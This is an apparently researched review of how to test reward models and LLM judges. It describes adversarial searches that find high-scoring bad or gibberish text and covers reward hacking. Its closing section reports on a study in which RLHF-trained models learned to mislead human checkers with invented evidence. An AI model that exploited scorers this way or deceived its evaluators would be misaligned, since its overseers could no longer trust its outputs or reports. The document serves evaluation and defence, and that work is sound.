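Extra length improves a text when it gives readers something they need, such as a missing step in a set of instructions, so a tester can't identify padding by counting words. It is better to cut the suspected padding, as with the shortened letter of complaint, and ask readers which version they prefer without telling them which one was cut.

Whether ornament improves a text depends even more on the kind of writing. An unusual word can be the best thing in a literary sentence but make a safety notice harder to understand.

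Whether an LLM judge rewards ornament can also depend on its written criteria. In one prompt, *Frankentext* (2025), a paper on making stories from fragments of existing texts, tells a Claude model to penalise "polished, ornamental, or overly literary prose" that feels mechanical, but to prefer striking language "even if rough, fragmented, or unusual". Heilig's sentence about the cryptographic hash is both ornamental and fragmented, so a judge following this prompt could justify either a high or a low score.

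If a reward model scores an ornate version of a text 2 points higher, the text and score alone can't show whether the model is biased or the ornate version is better. Readers suited to the text's purpose can tell which, if they judge the same versions in a blind comparison by the same criteria as the model. Other readers may have different preferences. People who liked lists in chatbot answers might dislike them in an essay, and professional writers might dislike them in both.

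If readers share a scorer's weakness, as Shevlin suspects, the comparison will show agreement and won't reveal the weakness. For factual writing, a tester can also ask readers what they learned from each version. If they prefer the version with more jargon but understand it less well, their preference is a poor standard for an explanation. Stories have no such test, so a tester has to rely on readers who have had time to read them closely.

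## What do automated searches for high-scoring bad text find?

A search program can find faults in the scorer that no tester suspected, because it keeps any change that raises the score, while a person who pads or decorates a text has to guess what the scorer rewards. The search must be constrained so that it doesn't simply find good writing.

### The search as an optimisation problem

The program searches for the text y that maximizes score(task, y). With a good scorer, this alone would lead to good texts, which is what best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning are for. A tester therefore also requires the text to stay bad, readable, or close to an original that people have already judged.

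The simplest search scores every possible answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had reward models score every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For models built on Llama 3, that meant about 128,000 answers. There are about 16 billion possible two-token answers, so a search for longer texts can try only a tiny share of the possible texts.

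Four studies of longer texts constrain the search in different ways. Tamber and colleagues edit answers that people rejected. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, which trains a language model to write answers on which two reward models disagree. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which uses the reward model to guide a language model as it writes an answer. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces TOMPA, which searches outside natural language.

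| Method | What the search maximises | What constrains the text | Access to the reward model | Evidence that the text is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits by Tamber and colleagues | Score of a rejected answer | It starts as the rejected answer and changes a little at each step | Scores only, except in one version that uses the model's internals | People preferred another answer before the edits |
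| Adv-RM | Score from the target model, minus a multiple of a second model's score | The target must score it above a typical answer | Scores from both models | Blind human readers and LLM judges |
| REFORM | Score of a bad answer (or the reverse for a good one) | Each token must be a likely continuation | Scores only | LLM ratings of harmfulness |
| TOMPA | Score alone | A fixed scrambling turns every answer into gibberish | Scores only | Anyone can see that it is nonsense |

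### Swapping words and inserting sentences

Tamber and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter reward model alongside two kinds of search-engine scorer. Retrievers find passages in a large collection that match a query, and rerankers put them in order.

The reward model test used tasks on which every model being compared already gave the highest score to the answer people preferred. A program then edited each rejected answer many times, and the attack succeeded if the edited answer outscored the preferred one. For the search-engine scorers, the program edited an irrelevant passage, and the attack succeeded if that passage ranked first.

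The test with inserted sentences used a different criterion for success. The program added a random, unrelated sentence to a good answer or a relevant passage, and the attack succeeded if the score rose at all.

| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude edits, such as deleting, repeating or swapping characters and words | 99.7% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Token swaps chosen with the help of the scorer's internals | 100% | 97.9% | 95.3% |
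| Swaps for words that a language model finds plausible in context | 100% | 93.8% | 99.3% |
| One unrelated sentence inserted | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.3% |

The last row can't be compared with the others. An inserted sentence needs to raise the score only slightly, but the program picks it at random and gets one try. An edited answer has to overtake a better one, but the program gets many thousands of tries. If each sentence had an independent 2.3% chance of raising the reward model's score, a program that tried 100 sentences would succeed on about 90% of texts. (The real figure would probably be lower, since the successes are likely to cluster on certain texts.)

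Keeping a reward model's internals secret would have given little protection. Searches that swapped in plausible words needed only the model's scores, and they took an average of 49 steps against the reward model, compared with 94 for searches that used its internals.

The figures for edits assume that a rejected answer is still worse after hundreds of changes, and that assumption isn't always safe. In one published example, the rejected answer explained how to build a program that generates racist insults. After 195 word swaps, its final steps said that sharing such material was dangerous and generating it illegal. The English was poor, but the answer had become less harmful, so some of the increase in its score may have been justified. Swapping in plausible words was the most successful attack on the reward model and is also the most likely to change an answer's meaning in this way.

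Larger reward models were not reliably harder to fool. Tamber and colleagues ran the same attacks on three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading family of reward models. Crude edits succeeded on 86.0% of answers with the smallest model, 57.3% with the middle one and 84.0% with the largest. The largest also raised its score for an unrelated sentence most often, though only 2.0% of the time.

### Why a small search budget makes a model look robust

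A search has a budget, which is the number of versions of a text it may try before it stops. Suppose a search must try 50 versions of one bad text to find one that outscores a good text, and 200 versions of another. With a budget of 100, it records the second text as a failed attack, although a longer search would find the reward model's fault.

Tamber and colleagues measured this effect on two retrievers, one ordinary and one trained to resist crude edits. The larger budget let the program try up to 16 times as many versions of each text.

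| Retriever | Attack success rate, small budget | Attack success rate, large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Trained to resist crude edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

The results with the larger budget show that the special training mainly made successful edits harder to find. That is still useful, but a tester who reported only the 9.3% from the small budget would give a false sense of security, because the training would seem to have nearly solved the problem. The same reasoning applies to reward models, though Tamber and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison on one.

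Attack success rates therefore mean little without the search budget. The average number of edits needed is often more informative, because it still distinguishes between two models when the search eventually succeeds against both. But a larger budget allows more changes to the text, so checking that the final version is still bad becomes more important.

### Disagreement as a sign of low quality

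Editing requires a text that people have already rejected. Bukharin and colleagues wanted to find bad answers from scratch, without human labels, so they used disagreement between reward models as a sign of low quality.

Two reward models tend to agree on text similar to their training data, because both learned from that data which answers people prefer. The data don't determine their scores for very different text, so those scores can differ widely. A large disagreement suggests that an answer is unusual, and an answer unlike anything a competent writer would produce is more likely to be bad than good.

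Disagreement alone isn't enough, since both models might consider an answer good and differ only about how good. Adv-RM therefore maximises this quantity:

target model's score − λ × second model's score

The weight λ is typically greater than 1. Suppose λ = 2 and scores are adjusted so that 0 is average. If the target gives answer A a 3 and the second model gives it a 1, the search's objective for A is 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. If they give answer B a 1 and a −1, the objective for B is 1 − 2 × (−1) = 3. The search therefore favours B, which the second model scores below average, even though the gap between the two models is 2 points for both answers. The search must also keep the target's score above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt.

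Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write answers that score well on this measure. Training starts from an ordinary chat model, so the early answers are normal prose.

The team first tested the method using a large reward model's scores in place of human judgments of quality, and trained two smaller reward models on its preferences. Disagreement between the smaller models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the answers that Adv-RM found (−0.70). Extreme disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but disagreement can't rank normal drafts.

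Both the unequal weighting of the two models and the requirement for a high score from the target made the search more successful. In the full version, 92.9% of the answers scored above average on the target and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the large model. With equal weights, only 16.4% did. Without the requirement for a high score from the target, none did, presumably because the search found text that both models scored low.

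Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. For each method, four people judged about 50 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them, and they could declare a tie. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored one answer higher but the judge preferred the other. An LLM judge's preference counted only if it chose the same answer whichever one came first.

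| Reward model attacked | Human readers | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | What the search found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Answers that just repeat the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron-70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Answers without punctuation |

Because people judged the results, this is some of the best evidence that a search has found real errors. The samples are small, but figures this high are unlikely to be due to chance. Synonym swaps, the strongest of the older attacks, succeeded only 13% to 20% of the time by the same human standard.

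The three weaknesses were also largely separate. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. A tester therefore can't expect one set of adversarial texts to expose every reward model.

### Errors that reward models share

Adv-RM can't find a fault that both of its reward models share. Suppose a padded answer has a true quality of −1, and both models overrate it by 2 points, giving it a score of 1. With λ = 2, its search score is 1 − 2 = −1, well below those of answers A and B. The search will therefore avoid this answer, even though the target model badly overrates it.

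Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) states the general rule that disagreement between judges reveals errors specific to one judge but not errors they all make. A preference for longer text is an obvious candidate for a shared error, since many reward models learn from similar data. The unusually low 24% in the table may be another case. Llama 405B belongs to the same family as the Llama-Nemotron model whose errors it was judging, and it was much better at recognising the bad answers found with the other two models. It may also have changed its choice when the order of the answers changed.

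Adding more reward models helps only if their errors differ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a writer model trained on the combined score of n unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many models would halve it. If the models share the same flawed preferences, part of the gap remains however many developers add.

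Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that groups of reward models were harder to exploit than single ones, especially if their members had been pretrained separately rather than differing only in their later training on preferences. But some reward hacking remained because every member made similar mistakes. So when Adv-RM finds nothing, the target model may be sound, or the second model may share its faults.

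### Letting the reward model guide the writing

REFORM doesn't need a second reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang count an answer as a valid failure only if it clearly belongs to the good or the bad class and the reward model scores it as if it belonged to the other.

To find overrated bad answers, the program starts with a language model trained on reversed preferences, so it tends to write answers people would reject. At each step, the language model proposes its most probable next tokens. The reward model scores the unfinished answer with each token added, and the program picks one that scores well and is fairly probable. To find underrated good answers, the program starts with a normally trained model and picks tokens that lower the score. The printed formula for good answers would favour improbable tokens, which is probably a sign error. The reward model was trained on finished answers,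 so its scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide.

REFORM is one of the few tests that look for good answers with low scores. It was better at finding them than making random changes or prompting a language model to vary chosen attributes. Those simpler methods did about as well as REFORM at finding bad answers with high scores.

No human readers checked the results. Pathmanathan and Huang used three automatic measures:

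- Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rated how harmful each new answer was, and the rating had to stay close to that of the original.
- GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, measured how predictable the words were, as a substitute for readability.
- The program counted how often a new bad answer outscored the original good one, or a new good answer scored below the original bad one.

These checks suit the experiment, which used two collections of preference pairs about safety. They are weak tests of writing quality, because a dull or repetitive answer can be harmless and highly predictable.

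In one published example, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers. The generated answer refuses and says that this is illegal, but it is full of misspellings and random capitals. The reward model scores it −1.21, while an answer that describes possible attacks gets 2.08. This order is clearly wrong if the score measures safety, though a score for writing quality should take some points off the refusal.

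When Pathmanathan and Huang let the search program choose from more of the possible next tokens, it found more bad answers that the reward models overrated, but those answers were harder to read. The two reward models were fairly weak, with 63% and 69% pairwise accuracy on ordinary test pairs, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on stronger ones.

### Searching outside natural language

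Adv-RM and REFORM both start with a language model that writes normal prose, which keeps them close to readable text. Zhang and colleagues removed that limit by using a fixed table to replace every token in a language model's answer with another token. The reward model scores only the resulting gibberish. That score is the reward for training the language model, which gradually learns to write answers that the table turns into high-scoring gibberish.

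The researchers mainly targeted the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. They compared the gibberish with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after the search | +43.78 | 100% |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish before the search | −18.15 | 1.1% |

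The high-scoring texts were repetitive mixtures of computer code terms and fragments of several languages. Nobody would accept them as answers, but under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 26.3-point lead over GPT-5's answer means that a reader would prefer GPT-5's with a probability of about four in a trillion.

The random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to all unfamiliar text. They were also as long as the longest answers the search could produce, so length alone doesn't explain the result. The gibberish from before the search rules out the substitution itself as the cause. The remaining explanation is that the search found particular patterns that the reward model scores highly.

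Length did matter in combination with those patterns. A second version of the attack used a different substitution and averaged +33.64. Cutting off the last eighth of its longest texts lowered the average score from above 30 to about 7, so a tester who tried only shorter gibberish would have missed the problem.

The attack also worked on a sister model built on Qwen instead of Llama. The attack's two versions averaged scores of +14.81 and +16.86 on that model, compared with +8.12 for GPT-5's answers and −7.94 for random tokens.

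### Would a writer model ever produce such text?

One objection is that a writer model would never produce this gibberish, because it starts out writing ordinary language and reinforcement learning usually penalises drift. Zhang and colleagues used no such penalty, and their language model wrote gibberish only because of the substitution. In best-of-N selection, the reward model scores only texts that the writer would have produced anyway. Pathmanathan and Huang similarly argue that the writer model should keep strange text out.

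Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out how strong this protection is. They searched for high-scoring strings of tokens against an older reward model, Starling-7B. The best string was so improbable that an ordinary writer model would produce it with a probability of about e^−1340. The usual penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the writer's probabilities have moved. If the writer used this string for just 1% of its answers, the divergence would be about

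0.01 × (1,339.7 + ln 0.01) = 13.35

and the average score would rise by less than 0.03 points. Limiting the writer to the best-scoring fraction p of its ordinary answers costs only −ln p. For the same 13.35, it could therefore always give an answer as good as its best one in 600,000. Training has no reason to choose the gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues' gibberish gains about ten times as many points per text, but it can be 15 times as long. It probably gains no more points relative to how improbable the text is, unless its repetitions make it much easier to predict.

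Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail if the scorer's errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that enormous overestimates are not extremely rare. A writer model could then raise its average score without limit by occasionally producing such overrated texts, while barely drifting from the original model and without improving quality. Samples from two reward models mostly looked light-tailed, which is reassuring. But the proof that training improves quality in the light-tailed case also assumes that the errors are unrelated to quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice.

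Against this objection, training a model on a reward model's scores is also a search for the reward model's errors. A penalty for straying from ordinary language does little to prevent faults that occur within it, such as padding or stock phrases. Adv-RM's generator began as a normal chat model, and some of what it found, such as text with missing punctuation, is close to what people write.

Unlike a writer model in normal training, though, that generator was searching for disagreement. Bukharin and colleagues also trained writer models directly on each reward model's score, for three times the training length that gave the best results. Human readers confirmed an error in only 18% to 24% of the resulting pairs, compared with 79% to 100% for Adv-RM. Many of the over-trained writers' answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM's success rates therefore show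 what a deliberate search can find and overstate what ordinary training is likely to find in the same time.

The objection is convincing for gibberish but much weaker for readable text. If a reward model will be used to train a writer model, the most relevant search works under limits similar to the writer's. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes such a search. Its attacking model maximises the score but is penalised for drifting from ordinary language, and penalised again if a separate detector flags its answer as an exploit.

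Gibberish is a more practical threat when a reward model ranks texts from the public, because those texts don't have to resemble a language model's output. Anyone who can see the scores can also search for gibberish that scores well.

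## How can testers show that a test text is really better or worse?

When a reward model gives the higher score to a text that a tester considers worse, either of them could be wrong. The test reveals a fault in the reward model only if the tester can show that the text really is worse, and that the score responded to the change under test. Six conditions help to show this:

| Condition | How to check it | Example of failure |
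|---|---|---|
| Readers agree that the text got better or worse | Have readers compare the two versions blind | A search program's edits raised the score of a harmful answer but also made it less harmful |
| Only the intended property changed | Measure other properties and try the opposite change | Hedged and exaggerated rewrites both scored higher, probably because a language model had polished both |
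| The text resembles what the scorer will meet | Mix test texts with ordinary ones and ask readers to find the altered ones | A search found high-scoring gibberish that a writer model would almost never produce |
| The readers suit the task | Compare the verdicts of different kinds of reader | A reward model trained on professional writers' edits could not predict chatbot users' votes |
| The question names the intended quality | Try the question on an obvious case | Several LLM judges could tell a story from its scrambled copy when asked which was "better", but not which was "more creative" |
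| The scorer has not adapted to the test texts | Make new texts by the same method | A GPT model apparently recognised nonsense phrases from a published experiment |

### How often do "harmless" edits change the meaning?

Researchers who attack text classifiers have studied this problem for years. A classifier sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. A typical attack swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier puts the text in a different category, and the attack counts as a success only if the text's meaning stays the same.

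*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examines two such attacks. In one example, a program replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike". The classifier's output changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, although a human reader might well have changed their rating too.

The team asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the edits preserved the meaning. The two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, where 4 meant "agree". The team then tightened one attack's limits on how much a replacement could differ from the original, and added a grammar checker. Its average rating rose to about 4, but its success rate on three sets of reviews fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. The earlier success rates clearly overstated the classifiers' weakness, but the lower ones may understate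 it, because the strict limits probably excluded some harmless edits too.

Loose limits can also make one search method look better than another. The newer of the two attacks had the higher reported success rate, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same limits to both, the older attack's search method did slightly better.

A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), tested nine word-swapping attacks by showing short reviews to 378 people. They put 28.1% of the altered reviews in a different category from the original. They also disagreed with the official category of 11.2% of the unaltered reviews, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points. People kept the original category for 87.5% of one attack's texts but only 55.4% of the texts from each of the two worst attacks, which is close to guessing.

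The number of words changed had no measurable effect on whether people still put a text in its original category. Limiting the number of edits is therefore not enough to preserve the category, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Later attacks have had the same problem. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a paraphrasing model trained to fool a classifier of financial news. It succeeded about eight times as often as the starting model. But in a small human check, only 59% of its adversarial texts kept their original category, compared with all of the starting model's. Counting only those that did, it succeeded less than five times as often (8 × 0.59 = 4.7). Training a model to fool a classifier tends to encourage changes in meaning, because they are an easy way to change the classifier's answer.

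Automatic checks can miss these changes. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes attacks that scored high on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, but a manual check found that only 11% of the texts preserved the meaning. In one case, "professional athlete" had become "professional maid". The measure scored each sentence separately and averaged the results. If nine of ten sentences are unchanged and score 1, and the tenth has a new meaning and scores 0.3, the average is still 0.93. Grammar checkers are not a safe substitute for readers either. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that a checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, while people who saw both versions said that the edits had added errors to 40.6%.

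A test of a reward model needs an even stricter check than these studies used. Replacing a word with a clumsy synonym may keep a positive review positive but make the writing worse, so a lower score would be justified.

### When experts don't accept the damage as damage

Degradation tests have the opposite problem, because a change intended as damage may do no harm. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened in a test of LLM judges. The texts are proposals for machine-learning experiments, so the test concerns sound methods instead of good prose. Each of the 1,858 pairs contains a proposal based on a published paper and a copy with one added flaw. The typical edit changed only 2% of a proposal of about 1,050 words.

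Language models checked that each edit would change the experiment, that a reader could detect the flaw from the text alone, and that no odd wording gave it away. People with graduate training in the field then reviewed 210 pairs, including 128 from the final benchmark. They first compared the two versions in each pair without knowing which was the original, then read a description of the intended flaw and decided whether it was real and serious.

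| How many of three leading LLM judges chose the original in both orders | Pairs reviewed | Share that reviewers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 66% |
| One | 43 | 74% |
| Two | 47 | 94% |
| All three | 41 | 93% |

Weighting these shares by how common each kind of pair is in the benchmark gives an estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid. But reviewers rejected about a third of the pairs that all three judges got wrong. For most of these rejected pairs, they agreed that the edit had changed the method but not that it had made the experiment clearly worse.

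A tester should give the scorer's apparent mistakes the most human checking, because some of them are actually the tester's. A test that keeps only difficult pairs will contain more of the tester's mistakes. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for some models, but they also chose many of the hardest ones for review. Only one person reviewed each pair, and that person knew that one version contained a planted flaw, so even the 86% is uncertain.

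### Rewriting a text twice

Even when readers confirm that a text got worse, they may not be able to tell which change lowered its score. Suppose a tester has a language model turn gloomy film reviews into cheerful ones, and a reward model's scores rise. If the language model also corrected the spelling, that correction could have raised the scores.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose rewriting the text a second time to restore the original property, then comparing the two rewrites. The language model has corrected the spelling in both, so spelling can't explain a difference between their scores.

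They tried this with a property that should not affect quality at all, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that did, then told GPT-4o to change the opening and nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the errors anyway. One review got these scores from a reward model:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
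| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across the whole collection, as the researchers added more errors, the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate, while the estimate from the two rewrites stayed near zero.

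The reason is simple if the score is a sum of two parts, one for the intended property and one for everything that rewriting changes by accident:

- Original: vowel + errors
- First rewrite: no vowel + no errors
- Second rewrite: vowel + no errors

Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the second's leaves only the effect of the vowel.

This works under two assumptions. One is that the rewrite has the same side effects in both directions. GPT-4o corrects spelling whichever way it changes the opening, so the corrections cancel out. But if it makes answers longer when asked for a formal style and shorter when asked for a casual one, the difference in length remains and may look like an effect of formality.

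The method also assumes that the two parts of the score add together without affecting each other. Suppose a reward model prefers cheerful reviews only when their spelling is good. Comparing two well-spelled rewrites would then show a preference for cheerfulness that the model does not have when it scores the badly spelled originals.

A tester can check for side effects by comparing the scores of the original and the second rewrite, since the intended property is the same in both. When Reber and colleagues did this with chatbot answers rewritten for sentiment, the scores clearly shifted, so comparing the originals with a single rewrite would not have been fair. Bharadwaj and colleagues guard against the same problem by comparing two GPT-4o rewrites with each other.

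The choice of method can change the conclusion about a reward model. For several leading models, simply comparing the scores of long and short answers suggested a much larger effect of length than RATE did, so some of the correlation between length and score probably comes from other features of long answers. One reward model was designed to be less biased than an earlier one, but its reduction in length bias appeared smaller under RATE than under the simple comparison.

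RATE estimates how much a property affects the score, on average. Readers still have to decide whether the effect is a mistake.

### Three attempts to make a story less predictable

Properties closely tied to quality are the hardest to isolate. Nik Khah and Bahreini wanted to test whether LLM judges prefer predictable stories. They needed pairs of stories that differed only in predictability, with the same writer model, the same prompt, and similar length and quality.

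The researchers measured predictability with a separate language model, OLMo-2's base model. This reader model assigns each token a probability based on the text before it, and the "surprise" is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the story. The first few tokens of any story are hard to predict, so very short stories looked unusual just because they were short. The researchers fixed this by putting the writing prompt before the story in the reader model's input.

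They also set a minimum quality standard before recording any ratings. For each method of making stories less predictable, the two researchers would score the stories in four sample pairs from 1 to 5 for whether they were coherent, complete and suited to the prompt. They would not know which story in each pair was meant to be less predictable. Every less predictable story had to score at least 3, and the median of their scores had to be at least 4. Setting the rule in advance, and recording the ratings before looking up which story was which, kept the researchers from accepting a flawed story just so the experiment could go ahead.

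The writer was Zephyr's final model. In the table, a positive gap means the stories were less predictable than their partners, and the ratings are in the same order in both columns.

| Method | Average gap in surprise | Ratings of the stories meant to be less predictable | Ratings of their partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the writer model for an improbable story | −0.031 | Not rated | Not rated |
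| Raise the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 | 0.768 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Select from ordinary stories | 0.176 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

Prompting the writer model for unlikely text did not work. When told to write something it would produce with a probability below 10%, it wrote about apocalypses, last phone calls and hidden rooms, which may be likely subjects for a language model writing a dramatic story.

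The sampling temperature controls how often a writer model picks less probable tokens. Raising it made the stories less predictable, as intended, and the reader model assigned their tokens less than half the usual probability, on average (e^−0.768 = 0.46). But the stories got worse. In one, a map shows a river, the next line says that the river "hasn't existed for centuries", and a character then asks how it can be missing from the map.

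For the remaining method, the researchers generated several ordinary stories for each prompt and paired a more predictable one with a less predictable one. Choosing the pair with the widest measured gap exaggerates the real difference, because a story's measured surprise depends partly on luck, such as whether it happens to contain a few unusual names. Luck tends to have increased the widest gap, just as the highest score among many drafts tends to be an overestimate.

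To correct for luck in the selection, they chose each pair using half of the tokens in the stories and measured the gap on the other half. The gap was 0.260 on the tokens used for choosing but only 0.176 on the held-out tokens, so luck accounted for about a third of it. Any tester who picks the most extreme texts needs a similar check on data not used to choose them.

Two of the four less predictable stories in this group scored below the floor. In one, an inherited debt became a thriving business, and in the other, a clock changed from a neon display to a metal ball. But their partners would have failed the same rule, with one score of 2 and a median of 3.25, so the low scores may reflect a weak writer model more than unpredictability. The temperature result is clearer because all the partners scored 5. However, one of the four "less predictable" stories in that comparison was actually the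 more predictable of its pair.

Nik Khah and Bahreini did not test any LLM judges with these pairs. They had themselves preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs they rated, so a judge that did the same might just have recognised the better story. Eight pairs and two raters, who settled their differences by discussion, can't show how predictability relates to quality in general. A stronger writer model, or human stories with human ratings, might provide the pairs they needed.

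### Would the scorer meet such a text?

A text can be worse in the intended way and still be unlike the texts the reward model will have to score. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people whether each review had been written by a person or altered by a computer. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. A tester who wants natural-looking texts should therefore aim for the suspicion rate of unaltered texts rather than zero.

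Much of the suspicion seems to have come from unclear writing. People suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews they found least clear, but only 25.5% of those they found clearest. Altered reviews also became harder to spot when Morris and colleagues tightened the attack's limits. People's accuracy in telling them from real reviews fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

Test texts for a reward model are usually best compared with the writer model's own output, because that is what the reward model will score. RATE's machine-written rewrites work well for this, but they are less suitable for testing a scorer of student essays, because GPT-4o removes the errors that students make. An unusual text can still expose a real fault, but it gives little idea of how often the fault will matter in normal use.

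### Which readers, and which question?

Two groups of readers can disagree about which text is better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers to compare pairs of literary passages. In each pair, a language model had written one passage and a trained writer the other, and the readers did not know which was which.

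When the language models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers judged the AI passage better written about 27% of the time, while the general readers did so about 57% of the time. These percentages are calculated from the published odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which are the squares of the ordinary odds. A tester could therefore get opposite labels for the same texts depending on which readers they recruit.

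The general readers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. This implies that two general readers would choose the same passage in roughly 55% of pairs, and two trained readers in roughly 77%. The general readers' overall preference is still meaningful because it comes from thousands of judgments, but one general reader's choice on a single pair barely helps predict another's.

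Experts and lay readers seem to value different things. In a similar comparison in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred the human text 82.7% of the time, while lay readers preferred it 44.0% of the time. Lay readers often explained their choice by saying that a text "flows well" or was easier to follow, while experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective and inner life. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also identifies a group, mostly lay readers, that cares most about accessible and varied language. The right readers depend on the text's purpose, so neither group is simply wrong.

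After Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon trained a model on each author's complete works, experts chose the AI passage 58% of the time and general readers 70%, so the experts were not simply prejudiced against AI. However, the experts had also written the human passages. None judged their own, but they may share the tastes of the writers they were judging.

Even with suitable readers, testers need to ask the right question. Morris and colleagues criticise earlier studies for asking people how "similar" two texts were. Two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning, so the researchers asked whether the edit had preserved the meaning. Asking which text is better has a comparable weakness, because each reader decides what "better" means. In a test of padding, testers could instead ask which answer would be more useful to the person who asked the question.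 Readers should also be able to say that they can't tell, as the reviewers in *Tampered ML* could, because otherwise a guess counts as a confirmed difference.

### Keeping the scorer from learning the test

A valid test can stop working once it gets into developers' training data. An LLM judge might learn the answers, or learn to recognise traces of how the testers made the damaged versions. Ebadian and colleagues therefore published only part of their benchmark. The released files also contain a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps developers check whether the files are in their training data.

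The most direct check is to make new texts by the same method. If a scorer does much better on the old texts than on equally difficult new ones, it has probably adapted to the old ones. *Tampered ML* did not release the program that makes its pairs, which makes it harder to train a judge to beat the test but also harder for outsiders to make new pairs for this check.

### Can a writer model learn to mislead readers?

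All these checks depend on readers, who can also be fooled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make this more likely. Their writer model answered questions about long stories by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Experienced readers had the story and three minutes to decide whether the answer was right.

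After the writer model was trained with a general reward model, readers accepted 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, although the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 points. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, readers accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. Training with a reward model made for this task gave a similar rise, from 41.0% to 65.1%. Some of the arguments written after training used invented or selectively chosen evidence.

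In a programming experiment, the writer model earned its reward by passing two simple tests, without a reward model. Students had ten minutes to check each program, and the share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 29.6% before training to 47.9% after it.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) disputes that this training was ordinary. It found that the code had cut the stories so short that the writer model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models did not see the stories. Neither the writer model nor the reward models could learn much about which answers were correct, so training mainly rewarded arguments that sounded convincing.

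When a newer writer model and the reward model received the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. But several things had changed at once. With the newer writer model and shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the writer model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain the original result.

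Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, and did so without human readers. They also report that the original researchers defend the limited information as realistic because people often lack the time to check long documents. Many human raters do lack that time, but this doesn't justify training a writer model on questions it can't answer. The evidence that standard training produces this effect is therefore weak, although the critics consider the risk plausible.

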